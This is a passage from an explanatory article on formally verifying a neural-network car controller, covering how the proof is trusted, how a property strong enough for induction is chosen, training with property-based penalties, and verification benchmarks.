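To trust the final theorem, engineers therefore have to trust the solver, the model of the car and wind, and Vehicle's translation of ψ into each tool's language, as well as the proof assistant's kernel. A proof certificate could remove the need to trust the solver, and Daggitt and colleagues expect to be able to connect certificates to Vehicle. They consider the risk of mistranslation low because Vehicle's language is small.

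Their appendix suggests that the risk is real. The Agda file scales a reading as (x + 4)/8, but the printed Rocq file omits the brackets, so Rocq would parse the formula as x + (4/8). The kernel would accept the proof with either formula, but unless the missing brackets are a misprint, the Rocq theorem concerns a car that feeds its readings to the network on a different scale from the one Marabou checked.

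### Finding a property that is strong enough and true

The main objection to splitting the proof is that someone has to find a ψ that is strong enough for the induction and also true of the network. If ψ allowed the car's network to deviate by 1.3, the invariant would not be preserved from one step to the next. Allowing only 0.1 would make the induction easy, but a trained network might not satisfy ψ.

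Daggitt and colleagues agree that choosing ψ usually requires deep expertise in the application, but point out that engineers have decades of experience deriving what each part of a system must do. In the car, they can work backwards from the width of the road. AI systems that write proofs could also suggest candidates for ψ, and the solver and the proof assistant would reject those that don't work.

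This reply is much less convincing for perception. Suppose the car used a second network to estimate its position from a camera image. The induction would not change, but the sensor error limit would become a property of that network, whose estimate would have to be within 0.25 of the true position for every image the camera could record. Nobody can define that set of images mathematically. The image generators and scans described earlier cover parts of it, and the system proof would hold only for those parts.

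Even with a suitable ψ, ordinary training often produces a network that violates it. Cordeiro and colleagues note that robustness concerns inputs outside the training data, so a network cannot learn it from the data alone. Their proposed remedy is to include the property in the training. Software can turn ψ into a penalty that is 0 when the network satisfies it and grows with the size of the violation. For the car, one such penalty is

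max(0, |c(x, y) + 2x − y| − 1.25).

If the readings are x = 1 and y = 0 and the network returns −3.5, the deviation is 1.5 and the penalty is 0.25. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty. Vehicle generates both the penalties and the solver's queries from the same text, which reduces the risk of training for one property and verifying another. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues trained the drug-dosing network this way, and Marabou then verified it.

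The solver still has to check the finished network, because a low penalty does not prove that the property holds. Certified training gives stronger guarantees, but for fewer kinds of property.

The robot benchmark offers some evidence that training can also make verification easier. It has two controllers, an ordinary one trained on individual states and a robust one trained on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds for the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds for the robust one, and JuliaReach could prove only the robust one safe.

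If training still falls short, engineers can change another part of the system. Suppose the best network they can train for the car deviates by up to 1.35. That is too much for a sensor with an error of 0.25, but a sensor accurate to 0.2 would allow any deviation below 2 − 3 · 0.2 = 1.4.
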